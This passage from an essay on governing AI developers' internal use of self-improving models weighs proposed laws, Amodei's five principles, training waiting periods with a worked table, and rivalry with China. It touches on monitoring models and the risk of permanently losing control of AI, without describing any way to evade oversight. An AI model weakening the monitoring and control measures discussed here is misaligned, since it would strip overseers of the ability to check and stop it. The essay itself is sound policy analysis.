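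Kwon and Casper's study covers a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, but not Illinois's law. The federal bill would let officials ask developers for code, training data and model weights (the model's parameters), but its main penalty would apply only if a company releases a model outside its own custody. A company could use a very capable system internally for years without officials knowing to ask about it.

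On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. An auditor with full access could notice a reckless run long before a regulator would. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a chief executive who wanted to start such a run could ignore it.

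None of these laws clearly gives an official the power to stop a training run before it starts. They might deter a company from starting one, since hiding a serious incident risks penalties and embarrassment. But in the scenario, the first outsiders to learn of the run would probably be its victims, as happened with Hugging Face in July.

### Seeing inside the companies

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by getting more information. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their models are improving, how they decide to give internal systems more access, and any incidents involving those systems. Generation time, which Ord wants companies to disclose, would fit on this list. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the evaluation group Apollo Research has also called for reports on how much of the research loop companies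 have automated.

Even with reports, regulators would still depend on what companies tell them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test models before internal deployment, or work inside the companies permanently. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power stations, and bank supervisors have similar access. In the scenario, an evaluator inside the laboratory could learn about the run at the first stage, when stopping it would be least disruptive.

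Amodei has moved towards the same position over the past year. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His November essay sets out five principles for a law, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

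1. Companies would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Evaluators inside every frontier company would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
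5. Regulators would block models that pass certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The first two apply when a run begins and give someone outside the company the power to stop it, so they would close most of the gaps that Kwon and Casper describe. The fifth is much less developed, because Amodei leaves the thresholds for an agency to set.

OpenAI proposed thresholds of its own on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that OpenAI suggests perplexity as one of the common measures of capability.

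Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. A company with a loss forecast can tell before a run whether the model is likely to cross a perplexity threshold, which a company on a yolo run can't do. But perplexity would not reflect much of what happens after pretraining. For example, reinforcement learning greatly improved DeepSeek's V3 at mathematics, though it was not aimed at making the model better at predicting ordinary text.

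### A speed limit on the loop

Anthropic is already trying a short version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. In the terms of Yudkowsky's example, the wait slows each generation of the chain reaction but leaves k unchanged.

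A waiting period lengthens the generation time, which matters far more when training runs are short. The table shows the improvement after one year, assuming, as in an earlier illustration, that each round improves software by 20 per cent.

| Length of a round without waiting | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
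| One month | 9-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| One week | 13,000-fold | 24-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold |

A 14-day wait barely slows progress with runs of today's length. If each round took a week, the same wait would reduce a 13,000-fold improvement to a 24-fold one. A rule that burdens companies little today could therefore greatly slow an explosion.

The rule is weaker than it looks in the table, where all research stops during the wait. The company could keep doing research with its previous model and collect ideas for a bigger next step. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt. And if it updated one model continuously, as Kwon and Casper expect companies to do with internal systems, it might be hard to say when training had ended and the wait should begin.

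Some critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months and give outsiders a realistic chance to study what was happening.

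Chan and colleagues suggest other limits, such as a cap on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Regulators could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads, which would let regulators stop a run if the company refused to. Governments would need to prepare any such tools in advance, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

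### Who controls the brakes?

Whoever has the power to stop dangerous research can also use it to decide which companies win. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except a favourite. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection to Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour, since they can afford the most lawyers.

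Amodei's plan partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies and letting states pass stricter laws. But a newcomer would face the full rules just as it became a serious competitor. Courts and published thresholds would probably limit favouritism better than the size exemption, because a company could show that officials had treated it differently from a rival with a similar model.

Delay also has downsides for the public. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI did cure diseases that quickly, a delay of 12 to 18 months would mean more deaths. That harm is still small compared with permanently losing control of AI, so the case for waiting depends mainly on how likely that loss is and whether the extra time would reduce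 the risk.

### Rivals who don't slow down

The most difficult objection is that other developers may carry on. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and gives this as a reason for common standards. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and a Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If one company refuses to wait, everyone else's caution could be nearly useless, which is why Amodei wants mandatory rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

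thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic has contributed to this problem. The company hopes that its good example will push rivals to adopt better safety practices, but by building ever more capable models it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that the leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If each wait of 60 to 90 days shortened that lead by the same amount, and Chinese developers never slowed down, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. Amodei would combine the waiting period with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, which might make the lead last longer.

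Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts this would be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

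Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland agree that developers should slow down, but disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If it takes a year or two, Amodei's waiting periods might provide most of the time needed without giving up America's lead, but if it takes a decade, no national law could provide enough time without China's cooperation.
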